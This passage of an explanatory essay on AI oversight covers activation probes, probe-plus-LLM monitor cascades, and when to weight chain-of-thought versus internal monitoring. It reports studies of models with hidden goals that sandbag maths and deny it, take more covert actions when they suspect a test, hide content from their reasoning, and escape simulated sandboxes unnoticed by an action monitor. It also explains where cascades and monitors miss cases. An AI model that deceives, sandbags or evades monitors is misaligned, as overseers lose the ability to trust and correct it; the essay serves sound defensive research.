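| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

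Kramár and colleagues report that this work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic has developed probes for jailbreaks and other harmful requests. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers have also tried low-compute monitors like these as the first stage of a cascade.

McKenzie and colleagues measured a cascade of their own. Their probe reads Llama-3.3-70B and looks for high-stakes conversations, those where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 43% of them, and the best language model caught 55%. They sent the k% of conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model, and averaged the two scores:

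s = ½ (s_probe + s_LLM)

Combining the probe with the language model monitor usually gave a higher AUROC than using either alone with the same amount of compute. The combination helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different errors. With the strongest language model, adding the probe reduced the compute needed but did not improve the best result.

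An overseer should not copy the median rule. It works in these tests because half of the conversations in each test set are high-stakes, so the doubtful ones lie in the middle of the ranking. If only 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, the doubtful ones lie near the top 1% or 2%, and the median rule would send the language model transcripts that are almost certainly harmless. Thresholds like those of Kramár and colleagues avoid this if the overseer sets them on realistic data.

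The probe also made errors that a second reader could correct. It rated a question about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes because of the word "emergency", and it failed to flag a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering".

The simplest cascade sends the text monitor only the transcripts that the probe flags, so both monitors must flag a transcript for it to be caught. In the invented example, suppose a looser threshold lets the probe catch 90 of the bad transcripts, with false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. The text monitor then reads 1,080 transcripts instead of 10,000. If the two monitors' errors are independent, it confirms 54 of the 90 and raises about 10 false alarms. This cuts the reading by 89% but catches 6 fewer bad transcripts than having the text monitor read everything. A bad transcript that the probe scores as harmless never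 reaches the text monitor, even if the model plainly wrote down what it was doing.

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect harmful requests in a user's prompt, McKenzie and colleagues' probes high-stakes content, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes lies. None of these monitors detects latent planning. The results support combining monitors in general, but an overseer can't assume the same overlap between monitors when a model plans silently.

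### From a readout to a test

A readout such as a Jacobian lens or a natural language autoencoder is more useful for suggesting explanations than for raising alarms. To test an explanation, the overseer has to predict what else would be true if it were right, and check that prediction with an intervention or with evidence from outside the model. Anthropic used this approach to trace Opus 4.6's Russian replies to badly translated training examples.

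The test has to distinguish between the possible explanations, which is difficult. One of the eight models with hidden goals had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it, and the probe could barely distinguish its false denials from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. Either the probe had failed or the model did not represent itself as having the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. But a denial that contradicts such an example is also the kind of lie on which they had trained the probe, so the score might have risen under either explanation. Their comparison of the probe with activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, is a more independent check.

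Causal tests also work on text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models wrote in their chains of thought that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks and fewer when they added them. On the same task, an overseer could edit the model's written suspicion and steer its internal representation of being tested, to see whether its behaviour depends on both.

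### Relying on internals where the model need not write

An overseer can also decide how much weight to give each monitor by testing whether the model needs written reasoning to do its tasks. Before deployment, the overseer runs the model on each type of task with its written reasoning suppressed and records how often it succeeds. If it nearly always fails, the chain of thought probably contains much of the reasoning, and the text monitor should get most of the weight. If it often succeeds, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden plan, and the overseer should lower the probe's threshold and run more readouts.

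In the invented example, suppose that half of the 100 bad transcripts and half of the harmless ones come from tasks that require writing. The text monitor catches 45 of the 50 bad transcripts from those tasks and 15 of the 50 from other tasks, for the same total of 60. The probe catches 35 in each half. An overseer who uses the text monitor for tasks that require writing and the probe for the rest catches 45 + 35 = 80, with about 149 false alarms. Flagging every transcript that either monitor flags catches 88 if the monitors' errors are independent within each half, but with about twice as many false alarms.

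Tasks of the second kind are becoming more common as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning text. A missing chain of thought in a difficult run is therefore a good enough reason to use internal methods, and it is easy to check for. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning.

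Models are also getting better at controlling the text they do write. Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 凤凰网's report on AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. Both results measure how well models can control their reasoning text when explicitly told to, not how often they do so unasked.

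Monitoring actions is not always a sufficient fallback. AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes under a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so its weakness is with short, simple actions, which are also the ones a model is most likely to manage without writing out its reasoning.

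The trigger can mislead in two ways. First, a model may need pages of reasoning to write a program but none to leave out one security check, so the overseer should test the harmful part of a task as well as the whole. In the filler experiments, Opus 4.5 carried out a small side task while multiplying, with no sign of the side task in the filler. Second, a model that recognises the measurement might underperform on purpose, so that it seems to need its written reasoning when it does not. OpenAI found examples of this behaviour in its tests of Astra. A high success rate without written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy than a low one.

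### Could internal methods replace the text?

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), written for AISI, draws on the institute's 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. It describes the written chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors, and monitoring actions as a minimum that is not sufficient by itself. It calls internal methods "a promising backstop", but considers them too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have begun using simple probes in production for some purposes. They use more advanced methods experimentally in audits, but Taylor and colleagues do not consider these methods ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

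Internal methods could also deteriorate along with the text. AISI says that current oversight relies partly on models having internal representations that people can interpret, which future systems may lack. The experts disagreed about the future of reasoning in vectors and about how far models will develop concepts that people do not share. If models came to reason in vectors and with such concepts, a lens that returns English words would reveal less just when overseers needed it most. In a personal footnote to the report, Jordan Taylor adds that misbehaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. The Bird Labs model on the free tier is an example.

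Many of the experts had more hope for a different substitute, training models to be honest and forthcoming about what they have done. They thought that with enough effort this could become a central part of oversight as models stop needing to write out their reasoning. They disagreed about whether such honesty would carry over from training to real use. A model's reports about itself also need to be checked by some other means, possibly a probe.

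In December, after those interviews, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were declining, some of them faster than AISI had expected. The evidence for probes has improved over the same months, mainly through the work on lies and sabotage. But Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with monitors that read only actions, so their results support adding probes to action monitoring more than they support no longer reading the chain of thought.
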